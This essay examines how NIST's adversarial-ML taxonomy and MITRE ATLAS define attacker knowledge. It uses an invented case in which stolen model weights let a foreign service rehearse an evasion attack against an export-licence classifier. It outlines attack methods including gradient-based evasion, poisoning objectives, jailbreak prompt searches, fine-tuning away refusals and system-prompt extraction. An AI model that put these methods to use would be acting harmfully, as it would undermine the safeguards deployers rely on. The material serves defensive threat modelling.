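# Attacker-knowledge levels in NIST and MITRE ATLAS threat models, and their use by governments deploying AI

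## What an attacker can know about an AI model

Attacker-knowledge levels describe how much an adversary knows about an AI system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses three levels, which range from black-box attackers, who can only send the system inputs and see its outputs, through gray-box attackers to white-box attackers, who know its internal workings in full. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists full access to a model as one of many techniques an adversary may use. Government agencies that run AI models can use either scheme to work out which attackers to prepare for.

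An attacker who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, is hard to prepare for. Suppose an agency uses a language model to sort export licence applications and flag some for official review. A foreign intelligence service breaks into a contractor's server and copies the weights. The agency doesn't notice, because the original file stays in place and the model keeps running. The service runs its copy on its own computers and tests an application for a shipment that the model should flag, rewording it thousands of times if necessary until the copy lets it through. Months later, a front company submits that version through the agency's web form, and the agency sees only this application, not the earlier attempts.

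The export-licence case is invented, but MITRE describes its main steps in ATLAS. According to MITRE, an adversary with an offline copy of a model can confirm that an attack works and then carry it out whenever they choose, and defenders may struggle to detect the testing. An attack that works on the copy may also work on many devices that run the same model. MITRE says adversaries may steal model files for their value as intellectual property or to prepare further operations. In this case, the theft is preparation for a later attack and does little damage until that attack takes place.

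### NIST and MITRE

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current vocabulary for attacks on AI used by NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn statistical patterns from data. The contributors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the American and British governments' AI institutes. The paper classifies attacks on predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, and on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It also describes countermeasures and their limits. It is meant to give the writers of later standards and practice guides a common language.

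The guidance is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. They also leave attacks on the computers that host a model to conventional cybersecurity. Their guidance therefore covers the attack that the service prepares with the stolen file, but not the break-in at the contractor's server.

MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres with US federal funding. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as a "living knowledge base" of what adversaries do to AI systems. It draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. ATLAS is based on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional computer intrusions, and both separate tactics (what the adversary is trying to achieve) from techniques (how the adversary tries to achieve it). MITRE intends ATLAS for people who assess threats, plan red-team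 exercises or build AI systems. ATLAS changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it has moved to monthly releases and gained more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of joint work with companies.

The two efforts have some shared origins. NIST's present taxonomy replaced a 2019 draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues), which had one author from NIST and four from MITRE.

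### The parts of a deployed system

An attacker can know some parts of an AI system and not others, and each part helps in a different way.

The architecture is the model's design, including the kinds of layers it has, their number, and how they connect. An attacker cannot run the agency's model from the design alone, but can use the design to build a similar one. MITRE points out that organisations often take a public architecture and train it further on their own data. An attacker who learns which architecture they chose can therefore build a more realistic stand-in to practise on. Even knowing the model's general family helps an attacker choose a method. If the model is a classifier, it also helps to know every category it can output, because an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has to know which answers are possible.

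The weights turn the design into a working model. With both, an attacker can compute the model's output for any input, and can also compute how that output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. This second quantity, the gradient, shows the attacker which changes are worth making. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal version of the task. Starting from a normal input x, the attacker looks for an altered input x′ that the model gets wrong and that satisfies

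D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where D measures how different the two inputs are and ε is the largest difference that the rules of the test allow. For an image, D might be the largest change to any single pixel. An attacker with the weights can nudge every pixel in the direction that increases the model's error, check the result and repeat. An attacker without them has to estimate that direction from many queries, or else prepare the attack on a different model and hope that it carries over.

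Text is more awkward to alter because words can't be changed in tiny increments, but gradients can still guide which words to swap. The attacker also doesn't always need to keep the change small. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malicious software, where the altered program only has to keep doing its harm. Similarly, the front company can rewrite its export application freely, provided that it still obtains a licence for the same goods.

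Hyperparameters are settings that the developers choose, such as how fast the model adjusts during training. They matter mostly to an attacker who has to train a replica, since someone who already has the finished weights has little use for them. Training data also helps an attacker build a replica, and MITRE notes that even public data resembling the victim's can help an adversary tailor an attack. Data that contains personal or classified records may also be worth stealing in its own right. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which researchers reconstructed training examples from the parameters of certain neural-network classifiers, so a thief who takes only the weights may also get some of the training data.

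A deployed language model usually has other components around it, such as a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the deployer places before the user's input. In the export-licence case, the prompt might list which goods and destinations the model should treat as suspicious, and an attacker who reads it learns what to avoid mentioning. If the model acts as an agent, meaning that it can operate other software, the configuration files may also reveal which tools it can use and sometimes the passwords for them.

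Filters are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs or outputs and block those that seem harmful. Other defences rephrase the input before the model receives it, or run the model on several randomly altered versions of the input and combine the answers. An attacker who knows about these defences can prepare for them. Otherwise, an input that worked on the undefended model may be blocked or changed before the model receives it.

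A stolen weights file does not usually contain the prompt or the filters, although MITRE notes that some file formats can bundle prompt templates and embedded instructions with the weights. The foreign service has therefore rehearsed against only part of the agency's system, and its application could still fail. But the missing parts may not protect the agency much. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60 per cent of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. They also warn that filters can be attacked, and that a filter built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

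### Knowledge, access and capability

Knowledge, access and capability are easy to confuse when describing an attacker. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned, such as the model's weights. Access is what the attacker can reach, such as a web form or a server. Capability is what the attacker can change, which might be the training data, the model itself or only the inputs.

In the export-licence case, the theft gave the foreign service knowledge of the model, but its only access to the running system is the web form that every applicant uses. It can change its own application there, but not the weights on the agency's server. The service needs the form to use its knowledge against the agency. If it lacked that knowledge, it would have to experiment through the form, and officials might notice a run of strange applications.

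NIST and MITRE divide attackers' knowledge and capabilities differently. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues treat knowledge separately from capabilities. For predictive AI they list six capabilities, including control over training data, control over the model, and query access, which is the ability to send inputs and receive outputs. Query access counts as a capability even though it changes nothing inside the system. They add that an attacker who cannot modify the data, code or parameters may still need access to them to mount stronger attacks.

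In NIST's taxonomy of attacks on generative AI, "model control" includes the ability to modify a model whose weights are openly available. By the same reasoning, someone who steals an agency's model controls the stolen copy and can, for instance, retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. This makes the copy more useful to the thief but doesn't change the agency's own model. A threat model, which describes the attackers a defender expects and what they can do, should therefore specify whether the attacker controls the agency's model or a stolen copy.

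MITRE ATLAS treats an attacker's knowledge of a model as a form of access to it. Its category for model access ranges from full knowledge of the model's internals to access to the physical place where the system gathers its data, such as a street in front of a camera. This suits a catalogue organized around the stages of an adversary's operation, because an adversary who steals a model learns its contents at the same time. It is less convenient for a defender who wants to work out what an attacker would know if the model had already been stolen.

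### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy may know everything about a cipher except its key. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret. It is a short value that the correspondents can change whenever they like, so an army that loses a cipher device can issue new keys and carry on.

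Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They argue that researchers testing a defence should assume the attacker knows exactly how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, but there must be an efficient way to replace it after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to extract any information about it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can qualify, but a fixed random quantity added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

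This carries over well as a rule for testing. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), which studies attackers who learn about a model's activity from a chip's power consumption, tested a defence that alters the data by a fixed, public rule. At the defence's strongest setting, one of the attacker's models reached 45.5 per cent accuracy when trained only on unaltered data, and 56.5 per cent when the same rule was applied to its training data. Testing only against an attacker who didn't know about the defence would have made the defence look more effective than it was.

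The principle carries over badly as a plan for recovery, because a model has nothing that corresponds to the key. The weights are the obvious candidate, but replacing them means training again, or at least adjusting the model and rechecking it, which is much slower and more expensive than issuing a new key. Replacing them may not help either, because attacks often carry over from one model to another. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that traces this to overlaps in where different models draw the boundaries between categories. Unlike a new cipher key, which makes the old one worthless, a new model that has learned the same task from similar data may well misjudge the same export application. Attackers may also be able to learn some of the weights through queries. Researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models, up to certain mathematical symmetries, purely by sending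 inputs, though this is far less than a thief gets by copying the file.

Defenders of AI models also have less assurance than cryptographers that their defences will hold against an attacker who knows everything about the system. Vassilev and colleagues contrast modern cryptography, which has formal proofs of security under stated conditions, with machine learning, where most defences are used because they have seemed to work. This somewhat overstates the certainty of cryptography, since most everyday ciphers are secure only if certain computations are too hard to carry out. But those assumptions have held up through decades of attack by people who knew the algorithms in full, and defences for AI models have mostly fared much worse against attackers with full knowledge.

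Several researchers have tried to supply the missing key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a classifier containing a secret block. The attacker may know the architecture and the training data but not the block's contents, and the paper does not consider an attacker who knows everything. In *Sitatapatra* (2019), the key is a mathematical function inside the network, meant to stop an attack on one copy from working on another copy with a different key. That would help an organisation with many devices in the field, but the designers concede that a separate key for each unit would be impractical in a mass-market product costing a few dollars. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) is closest to the original idea. Its key scrambles each image just before the image enters the model,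 so a thief who copied only the weights would not have the key. Replacing the key still requires retraining the model.

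## How NIST defines white-box, gray-box and black-box attackers

Vassilev and colleagues define NIST's three levels of attacker knowledge in less than a page. The latest edition listed on NIST's web page for the work came out in March 2025. NIST replaced the file in April to update author affiliations and improve the text descriptions of the figures, and in June it reported an error in the index, but neither notice concerns the definitions.

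### The three levels and their purposes

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, which Vassilev and colleagues say includes the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters. They don't list the weights, though an attacker with full knowledge would presumably have them. They acknowledge that these assumptions are very strong, and make them mainly to test systems against "worst-case adversaries" and to evaluate defences. The white-box attacker is therefore mainly a tool for testing, in the spirit of Kerckhoffs's principle, rather than a prediction about who will attack.

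A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system. The attacker may be able to query the model but has no other information about how the developers trained it. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks "the most practical" because they use only interfaces open to ordinary users.

Black-box attackers differ in how much they can learn from each query. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can change the input slightly, see how the scores change and estimate the gradient from the differences. If it returns only a final label, the attacker has to search for the boundary between two categories by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. With a language model, it also helps the attacker to be able to adjust settings or see the probabilities behind each word.

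Real attacks give some support to the claim that black-box methods are the most practical. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that several US state workforce agencies used. People wore masks or submitted deepfakes and other people's pictures to claim unemployment benefits. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used mathematical optimisation.

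But these figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed. They would be unlikely to include a foreign intelligence service that rehearsed on a stolen copy and then submitted one successful export application. They show what ordinary fraudsters do and are weaker evidence of what a state would do.

Gray-box attackers fall anywhere between the other two levels. For example, they might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data. Vassilev and colleagues also mention attackers who have data with the same statistical distribution as the training data and who know the feature representation, which is how the system turns raw records into the model's inputs. They consider knowledge of the feature representation important in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where developers often extract features before training a model.

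By these definitions, the service that stole the export-licence model is a gray-box attacker, because it has the model's parameters but not its training data. NIST lists this combination as an example of gray-box knowledge.

### How the label for a weight thief changes

The same thief is a white-box attacker in other parts of the taxonomy. Evasion means altering an input so that the model misjudges it, and Vassilev and colleagues require a white-box evasion attacker to have full knowledge of only the model's architecture and parameters. They cite their general definition as the basis for this, even though that definition also includes the training data.

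The table compares their uses of the term. Of the attacks it lists, availability poisoning corrupts the training data to make the whole model perform badly. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Property inference seeks overall facts about that data, such as the share of people in it who have a sensitive characteristic.

| Part of the taxonomy | What a white-box attacker knows | Label for a thief who has the weights and architecture but not the training data |
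|---|---|---|
| Attacker knowledge (2.1.4) | The full system, including training data, architecture and hyperparameters | Gray-box |
| White-box evasion (2.2.1) | Architecture and parameters | White-box |
| Early availability poisoning (2.3.1) | Training algorithm, feature representations, training data and model | Gray-box |
| Membership inference (2.4.2) | Architecture and parameters | White-box |
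| Property inference (2.4.3) | The full model | White-box |
| Attackers of generative AI (3.1.3) | The full system, "including model weights" | Unclear |
| Prompting attacks that use open-weight models (3.3.1) | Openly available weights | White-box |

The definitions differ partly because the attacks need different information. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, an early evasion technique, takes a single step:

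x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker uses the gradient, ∇ₓL, to change every part of the input by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. The formula does not use the training data, so knowing the architecture and weights is enough to carry out the attack.

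Poisoning is different. The attacker adds a set of bad examples P to the training data D and wants the resulting model to make as many errors as possible:

choose P to maximise L(θ*, test data), where θ* minimises the training loss on D ∪ P

Each choice of bad examples P produces different weights θ*, and the attacker needs the training data D to calculate them exactly. An attacker who has stolen only the finished weights would have to guess how adding P to D would have changed them, by training a substitute model on similar data.

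In membership inference, white-box knowledge has to exclude the training data, because an attacker who already had the data would have nothing left to infer.

Each use of the term is reasonable for its own attack, but Vassilev and colleagues don't tell readers that the meaning changes. This is most awkward for generative AI, where they describe a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system, "including model weights", and refer readers to the general definition, which includes the training data. Yet they later write that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, offer "ready white-box access". They also note that few developers of large general-purpose models publish key details about their data sources. If white-box knowledge required the training data, most open-weight models would give an attacker only gray-box knowledge.

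Vassilev and colleagues don't define "white-box", "gray-box" or "black-box" in their glossary. They say the glossary covers terms not defined in the main text, but it also includes several that are, such as "query access" and "model control".

The thief can do the same things under either label, but the choice of label matters when an agency uses it in a contract or a plan. Suppose the agency orders a "white-box test" of its export-licence model and cites NIST. One contractor might ask only for the weights. Another might also ask for the training data, which the agency may not have if it bought the model from a developer. A third might test the model with the weights alone and report that the test was only gray-box. All three could cite a passage in the taxonomy to support their reading.

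### Finer divisions of gray-box knowledge

The gray-box level covers attackers with very different abilities. Someone who learns from a press release which public architecture the agency used is a gray-box attacker, and under the general definition so is someone who copied all of the model's weights. Only the second attacker can compute gradients on the agency's actual model.

Vassilev and colleagues credit Suciu and colleagues with a framework for classifying gray-box attacks. They don't reproduce its categories, but in the examples after the citation, they distinguish between knowledge of the architecture, the parameters, the training data, similar data and the feature representation. They cite the same work in discussing gray-box poisoning, in which the attacker prepares bad training examples on a substitute model and then uses them against the target.

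The 2019 draft by Tabassi and colleagues makes such a division explicitly, listing four kinds of partial knowledge: the architecture, the parameter values, the training method and the training data. If an attacker either has or lacks each of these, there are 16 combinations. Excluding complete knowledge and no knowledge leaves 14 kinds of gray-box attacker. Not all of the 14 are realistic, since parameter values are of little use to someone who can't work out how they fit together. A planner could still use the list to describe the export-licence thief precisely, as someone who knows the architecture and parameters, doesn't know the training data, and perhaps knows part of the training method. That description would be correct whichever definition of white-box the planner preferred.

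### Knowledge of defences and control of the model

Vassilev and colleagues add that their general definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the system's defences. They want defences tested in this way, and cite one group of researchers whose adaptive attacks got past all 13 of the published defences they targeted.

If white-box knowledge includes the defences, the export-licence thief also falls short because the stolen file doesn't include the agency's filters. How much this matters depends on what "the system" means, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that they use the word in more than one sense, sometimes even for the organisation around the technology. Their narrower account of white-box evasion mentions only the model's architecture and parameters. A tester who had the weights but knew nothing about the filters would meet that requirement.

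The term "adaptive" is also used for attacks that need no inside knowledge. In the Crescendo attack, the attacker starts with harmless-looking requests and gradually leads the model towards a forbidden answer, adjusting each message to the last reply. This requires only query access. An agency that wants testers to know about its defences should therefore say so directly, because a request for "adaptive" testing could also mean testing without that knowledge.

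NIST also separates an attacker's knowledge from "model control", the ability to change the model's parameters. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further, through an online service. Vassilev and colleagues count this as model control, although the customer may never see the weights. The export-licence thief knows every weight but cannot change the agency's own copy. The thief would therefore rank above the customer in a threat model that recorded only knowledge, and below the customer in one that recorded only control of the deployed model.

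The diagrams in the taxonomy show which capabilities each attack requires and what it achieves. They indicate the attacker's knowledge only in the name of one attack type, black-box evasion. Similarly, NIST gives black-box evasion its own identifier, NISTAML.025, but groups white-box and gray-box evasion under the general identifier for evasion, NISTAML.022. An agency that recorded its expected threats by identifier would therefore have to add a note to show that it was preparing for an attacker who has the model's weights.

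### How the wording changed from 2019 to 2025

The uncertainty about whether a white-box attacker knows the training data goes back to the 2019 draft. Tabassi and colleagues gave this attacker complete knowledge of the model in their main text, including its architecture, parameters, methods and data. In their glossary, the attacker knew the parameter values, architecture and training method, and "in some cases its training data as well", which at least showed that usage varied. The glossary covered all three levels and gave them the plainer synonyms perfect-knowledge, limited-knowledge and zero-knowledge attacks. It also defined a threat model as the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities "that a system is designed to defend against". The 2025 glossary has no entry for threat model, although the term appears throughout the text.

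NIST withdrew that draft in March 2023 and published a new one, in which Oprea and Vassilev introduced the general definitions still in use. They listed the training data, architecture and hyperparameters as examples of what a white-box attacker knows. They omitted the parameters, which Tabassi and colleagues had named, and gave no reason. This may have been an oversight, since their examples of gray-box attackers show that they regarded the parameters as something an attacker could know.

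The 2023 draft also shows that government security agencies took an early interest in the taxonomy. Oprea and Vassilev thanked people from the US Department of Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security for comments on an earlier version. Those comments don't show that the agencies used the taxonomy for planning, but their staff did have a chance to raise problems with it.

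The finished version of that draft is dated January 2024, though NIST calls it the 2023 edition. Vassilev and colleagues added a part on generative AI and left the general definitions almost unchanged. They described the attacker's knowledge as one of five "dimensions of AML [adversarial machine learning] risk assessment". In 2025 they kept the five dimensions but presented them only as ways to classify attacks. This small change made the levels slightly less connected to the decisions an agency has to make.

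Other changes in 2025 gave the weights more attention:

- Vassilev and colleagues added the statement that a white-box evasion attacker has full knowledge of the architecture and parameters. The previous edition had no such statement in its discussion of white-box evasion, though it did describe early attacks in which the adversary could inspect the entire model.
- They had previously written that all privacy attacks use query access. They now make an exception for those that require knowledge of the training data, architecture or parameters. This allows for an attacker who studies a copy of the model and never queries the original.
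- They had called access to the data, code or parameters crucial for white-box attacks. They now say that it may be crucial for stronger ones.

The 2025 edition states the narrower meaning of white-box more clearly than its predecessor did, but it does not revise the general definition to match, so the contradiction between the two is also clearer.

### What NIST leaves to others

Vassilev and colleagues recognise that an attacker can move from one level to another. They describe model extraction, in which the attacker learns about a model's architecture and parameters by querying it, as often a step towards other attacks. They write that attackers who know the weights and architecture can launch the more powerful attacks typical of white-box or gray-box settings. Preventing extraction therefore also helps to prevent those later attacks.

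This reasoning applies equally to a thief who copies the file. But queries are a poor way to obtain an exact copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that exact extraction is impossible, and that even building a model that behaves identically is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case. These results concern the hardest cases, and researchers have calculated the weights of some networks from their answers to queries. Copying the file, which the taxonomy leaves out, gives the attacker every weight at once, whatever the size of the model.

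Vassilev and colleagues assign attacks on the computers that host a model to conventional cybersecurity. In the March 2023 draft, Oprea and Vassilev called such attacks "out of scope". Since the next edition, Vassilev and colleagues have referred readers to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies" for them. A good argument for this division is that security specialists already have detailed catalogues of network intrusions, and an intruder steals a weights file in much the same way as any other file.

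The boundary is not entirely consistent, however. Vassilev and colleagues include side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from physical traces such as electromagnetic signals, under model extraction. They also include Rowhammer, which exploits memory errors and requires the attacker to run a program on the same machine as the model. The taxonomy therefore covers an intruder who runs a program on the agency's server and uses memory errors to learn about the model, but not one who copies the model file from the same server. Yet the glossary defines model extraction as any privacy attack that extracts details of the architecture or parameters, without mentioning queries, and read literally, that could cover simple copying.

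The recommended defences follow the narrower meaning. Vassilev and colleagues suggest defending against extraction by limiting the number of queries, watching for suspicious ones and designing models that leak less through side channels. They caution that determined attackers with enough resources can get around these measures. None of the measures would stop someone from copying a file off a contractor's server. A diagram of an AI model's life cycle lists cybersecurity and insider threats among the things it does not show.

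Vassilev and colleagues write that securing AI systems will require combining defences from adversarial machine learning with established cybersecurity practices, and that how to relate the two is a matter for further work. Weight theft concerns both fields. A cybersecurity team may treat the incident as closed once it has removed the intruder, and the team that tests the model may never learn that an attacker now has the weights.

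The taxonomy also "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should decide whether and how to use AI systems, given the attacks they face and the limits of the available defences. On this, Vassilev and colleagues point to other publications, including NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of general-purpose models and its risk profile for generative AI. They do discuss how much an organisation can learn from testing, and cite a theoretical result implying that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training can make the behaviour rarer, but the model remains open to attack unless the behaviour is removed completely.

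They argue that testing is worthwhile even so, because it can block many lines of attack and make success too difficult for many attackers. This argument is weaker against someone with a stolen copy of the model, who can keep trying in private, limited only by computing time. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could find. They conclude that organisations which rely on models for high-stakes decisions may need measures beyond adversarial testing, but they don't specify what an agency should do if it learns that someone has copied its model.

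## How MITRE ATLAS describes full access to a model

ATLAS covers the theft of model files, which NIST (2025) leaves to conventional cybersecurity. The July 2026 release has separate techniques for stealing a model, having full access to it and using that access to prepare an attack. An agency can therefore use one catalogue to follow the whole export-licence case, from the break-in at the contractor's server to the front company's application.

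### Tactics and techniques

ATLAS groups its techniques under 16 tactics, or goals, and one technique can serve several of them. An input that fools a model might let an impostor past a face check, hide malicious software from a detector, or directly cause the harm the adversary intended. MITRE therefore links the technique Evade AI Model to three tactics: Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact.

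ATLAS lists its tactics in a fixed order, from Reconnaissance to Impact, but adversaries don't have to follow it. The foreign service gathers the weights file (Collection, twelfth in the order), sends it out of the network (Exfiltration, fifteenth), and so gains access to the model (AI Model Access, fourth). It then prepares its application (AI Attack Staging, thirteenth) and submits it (Impact, sixteenth). An agency that read the list as a timeline might think the operation ended with exfiltration, when most of the work on the model comes afterwards. Readers can find the actual order of events only in the case studies, where MITRE links each step to the next.

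Fourteen of the ATLAS tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK, the older catalogue of computer intrusions. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, and an attacker would use stolen weights in these. A security team that planned from ATT&CK alone would have tactics for the break-in and the theft, but none for what the thief does with the model afterwards.

### Four ways to reach a model

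MITRE lists four techniques under AI Model Access:

- **AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040).** The adversary sends inputs through an interface meant for other programs, often as a legitimate customer. This can help the adversary learn what kind of model it is, test an attack or deliver one.
- **AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047).** The adversary uses a product that has a model somewhere inside it. Logs or metadata may reveal details of the model or its outputs. The agency's web form belongs here.
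- **Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041).** The adversary changes what the system's sensors pick up, for example by putting a printed pattern in front of a camera.
- **Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044).** The adversary knows the model's architecture, its parameters and its "class ontology", the set of categories it can output.

An adversary can use several of these types of access in one operation, and they are not levels on a scale. The foreign service, for example, has full access to a copy of the model on its own computers but reaches the running model only through the web form. MITRE notes that adversaries may use different levels of access as an attack proceeds.

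Many applications run on the same commercial models, and MITRE warns that adversaries may look for weaknesses through a model's API and then target other applications built on it. If the agency rents its model, an attacker can also open an account with the developer and practise there. The developer might notice, but the attempts wouldn't appear in the agency's logs. This attacker can do less than the thief, because they see only the model's outputs and the developer may have added its own filters.

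MITRE's entry for full access uses the term "white-box", in quotation marks. It requires neither training data nor knowledge of the prompt or filters, so it is closer to NIST's narrow definition of white-box evasion than to NIST's general definition. The ATLAS definition also includes the class ontology, which neither NIST definition mentions. For an image classifier, this is just a list of labels, but its meaning is less clear for a language model, which can output any text. The categories that matter to the export agency, such as "flag" and "pass", might appear only in the system prompt, in which case a thief who took only the weights would not know them for certain. MITRE wrote the entry in May 2021, before language models were in wide public use, which may explain why it suits classifiers better.

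MITRE doesn't specify how an adversary gets full access. It says that adversaries with full access may exfiltrate the model to work offline. This describes an insider who can already open the file and then decides to take it. An outside thief gets access by copying the file. Others don't need to steal the model, because the developer has published the weights or because the model is inside an app or device that they can buy and take apart.

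MITRE uses the term "proxy model" for a replica that an adversary trains on the target model's answers. It classifies attacks prepared on a proxy as Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002), even though the adversary can see everything inside the proxy, because the classification depends on access to the target's own weights.

ATLAS uses the same terms as NIST, but not as a set of levels. "White-box" and "black-box" appear in the names of techniques. "Gray-box" appears in advice about where to run a model. MITRE suggests computing features in the cloud to prevent gray-box attacks, in which the adversary has access to the preprocessing methods. NIST uses "gray-box" for this and many other kinds of partial knowledge.

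### The path from stolen file to live attack

Suppose the foreign service is already inside the contractor's network. It searches the places where MITRE says organisations keep models (software repositories, container registries, model repositories and object stores) and collects the weights file (AI Artifact Collection, AML.T0035). The contractor could notice this if it logs who opens the file and someone reads the log, but a thief using a stolen employee account may look like an employee doing ordinary work.

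Next, the service sends the file out (Exfiltration via Cyber Means, AML.T0025). MITRE describes this technique in two sentences, one of which refers readers to ATT&CK. Weights files are often large, so a sudden transfer might stand out, but adversaries may send the file in small pieces over several weeks, which is easier to miss. After this, no step takes place on a network that the agency or the contractor controls until the attack itself.

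When the service loads the file on its own computers, it has full access (AML.T0044). Nothing changes on the agency's side at this point.

The service now looks for a version of the application that its stolen copy of the model will pass. In White-Box Optimization (AML.T0043.000), the adversary adjusts the input directly against the target model, and MITRE describes the results as "most effective against the target model". An adversary with only API access generally gets weaker results, needs more queries and may have to send them through an interface that the victim monitors. Using a proxy model avoids the monitoring, but the proxy must be close enough to the real model. A stolen copy matches the real model exactly, and the adversary can test inputs on it without the victim seeing. MITRE acknowledges that staging techniques carried out offline are difficult to mitigate.

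The service then checks that the finished application gets through (Verify Attack, AML.T0042). MITRE links four mitigations to this technique. Three of them (less detailed outputs, query limits and access controls on the production system) protect the live interface, which the service isn't using. MITRE acknowledges that query limits may not protect against attacks on an offline model. The fourth mitigation, controlling access to stored models, would have had to prevent the theft.

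The stolen copy lacks the agency's prompt and filters, so the service might first send one or two harmless trial applications through the web form. MITRE notes that an adversary can verify an attack with a minimal number of queries, and two applications among thousands would probably not worry anyone.

Finally, the front company submits the real application (Evade AI Model, AML.T0015). The agency can see this step because the application is in its own records, but the model has marked it as unremarkable. A separate detector might still catch it, or an official might find it by reading a random sample of the applications the model passed, if the sample includes this one.

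The agency can observe the beginning and end of this path but little or nothing in between, and it has to connect the two, which may be months apart. If the contractor had reported the missing file, an investigator who found the successful application would have more reason to suspect rehearsal.

How an agency classifies the theft may affect whether anyone makes that connection. MITRE also lists AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004) under Impact, as an economic harm to the victim, and gives the example of a thief who can use a paid service without paying. This may well be the main loss for a company that sells access to its model. A government agency that recorded the incident only as intellectual property theft could reasonably conclude that it had lost very little, because it doesn't sell access to its export-licence model.

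### Language models and the jailbreak entry

MITRE tags each technique with the kinds of system it applies to. It tags Full AI Model Access and Verify Attack for predictive, generative and agentic AI, but tags White-Box Optimization and its parent technique, Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043), only for predictive AI. The entry for full access refers readers to Craft Adversarial Data as something an adversary can do with a stolen model, even though ATLAS doesn't list that technique for language models.

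This is a gap in the catalogue, not a protection that language models have. MITRE covers part of it in another entry, LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), which carries the generative and agentic tags. A jailbreak makes a language model ignore its safety training or other restrictions and produce something that it should withhold. The entry describes two ways in which the weights help:

- **Finding a prompt.** Algorithms can search for a string of text that makes the model comply. Some automate tricks that people use, such as role-play. Others optimise the string piece by piece, and the result often reads as nonsense. MITRE considers both black-box and white-box versions viable.
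- **Changing the model.** The adversary can fine-tune the weights to reduce refusals, edit particular parts of the model, add small extra components called adapters, or remove safety mechanisms.

Against a deployed system, using a copy of the model to find a prompt is more useful than changing the copy, because the adversary can send the prompt to the original model, while changes to the copy don't affect the original.

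The jailbreak entry only partly fills the gap. MITRE describes white-box prompt searches as applicable "in the open-source setting", where the adversary has full access to the weights. Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same access. The entry does include adversaries who gain full access to the target when it discusses changing the weights, but an agency with a closed model could still conclude that the sentence about prompt searches didn't apply to it.

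The export-licence attack also isn't a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, because the front company wants the model to misjudge an application, not to reveal anything forbidden or drop its safety training. If the agency regards the model as predictive AI because it sorts applications, White-Box Optimization describes the preparation well. If the agency regards it as generative AI because it is a language model, the nearest entries are LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), in which an input makes the model act in unintended ways, and LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065), in which the adversary uses knowledge of the system to write and refine a prompt. MITRE doesn't mention weights in either entry. Two careful analysts could therefore draw up different lists of threats for the same model, and only one list would include optimisation against the weights.

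MITRE doesn't link its LLM Jailbreak entry to the mitigations for protecting stored models or choosing where to run them. An agency that started with that entry would therefore find advice on filters, instructions and training, but nothing to suggest that keeping the weights secret makes jailbreaks harder to find.

### Mitigations before and after a theft

ATLAS links 37 mitigations to techniques. Only two of them are linked to Full AI Model Access, and both are meant to stop the adversary from getting the model.

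Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005) restricts who can reach stored models and training data. MITRE lists it under the project stages up to evaluation but not under deployment, although its description mentions production models. In the export-licence case, the file was on a contractor's server while the model was in use, so a reader who looked up mitigations for the deployment stage could miss the relevant one.

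AI Model Distribution Methods (AML.M0017) concerns where copies of the model go. MITRE recommends running models in the cloud where possible, because whoever holds a device may be able to access the model on it. This is sound advice for a model in a drone or a phone, but it wouldn't have helped the export agency, whose model was already on a server.

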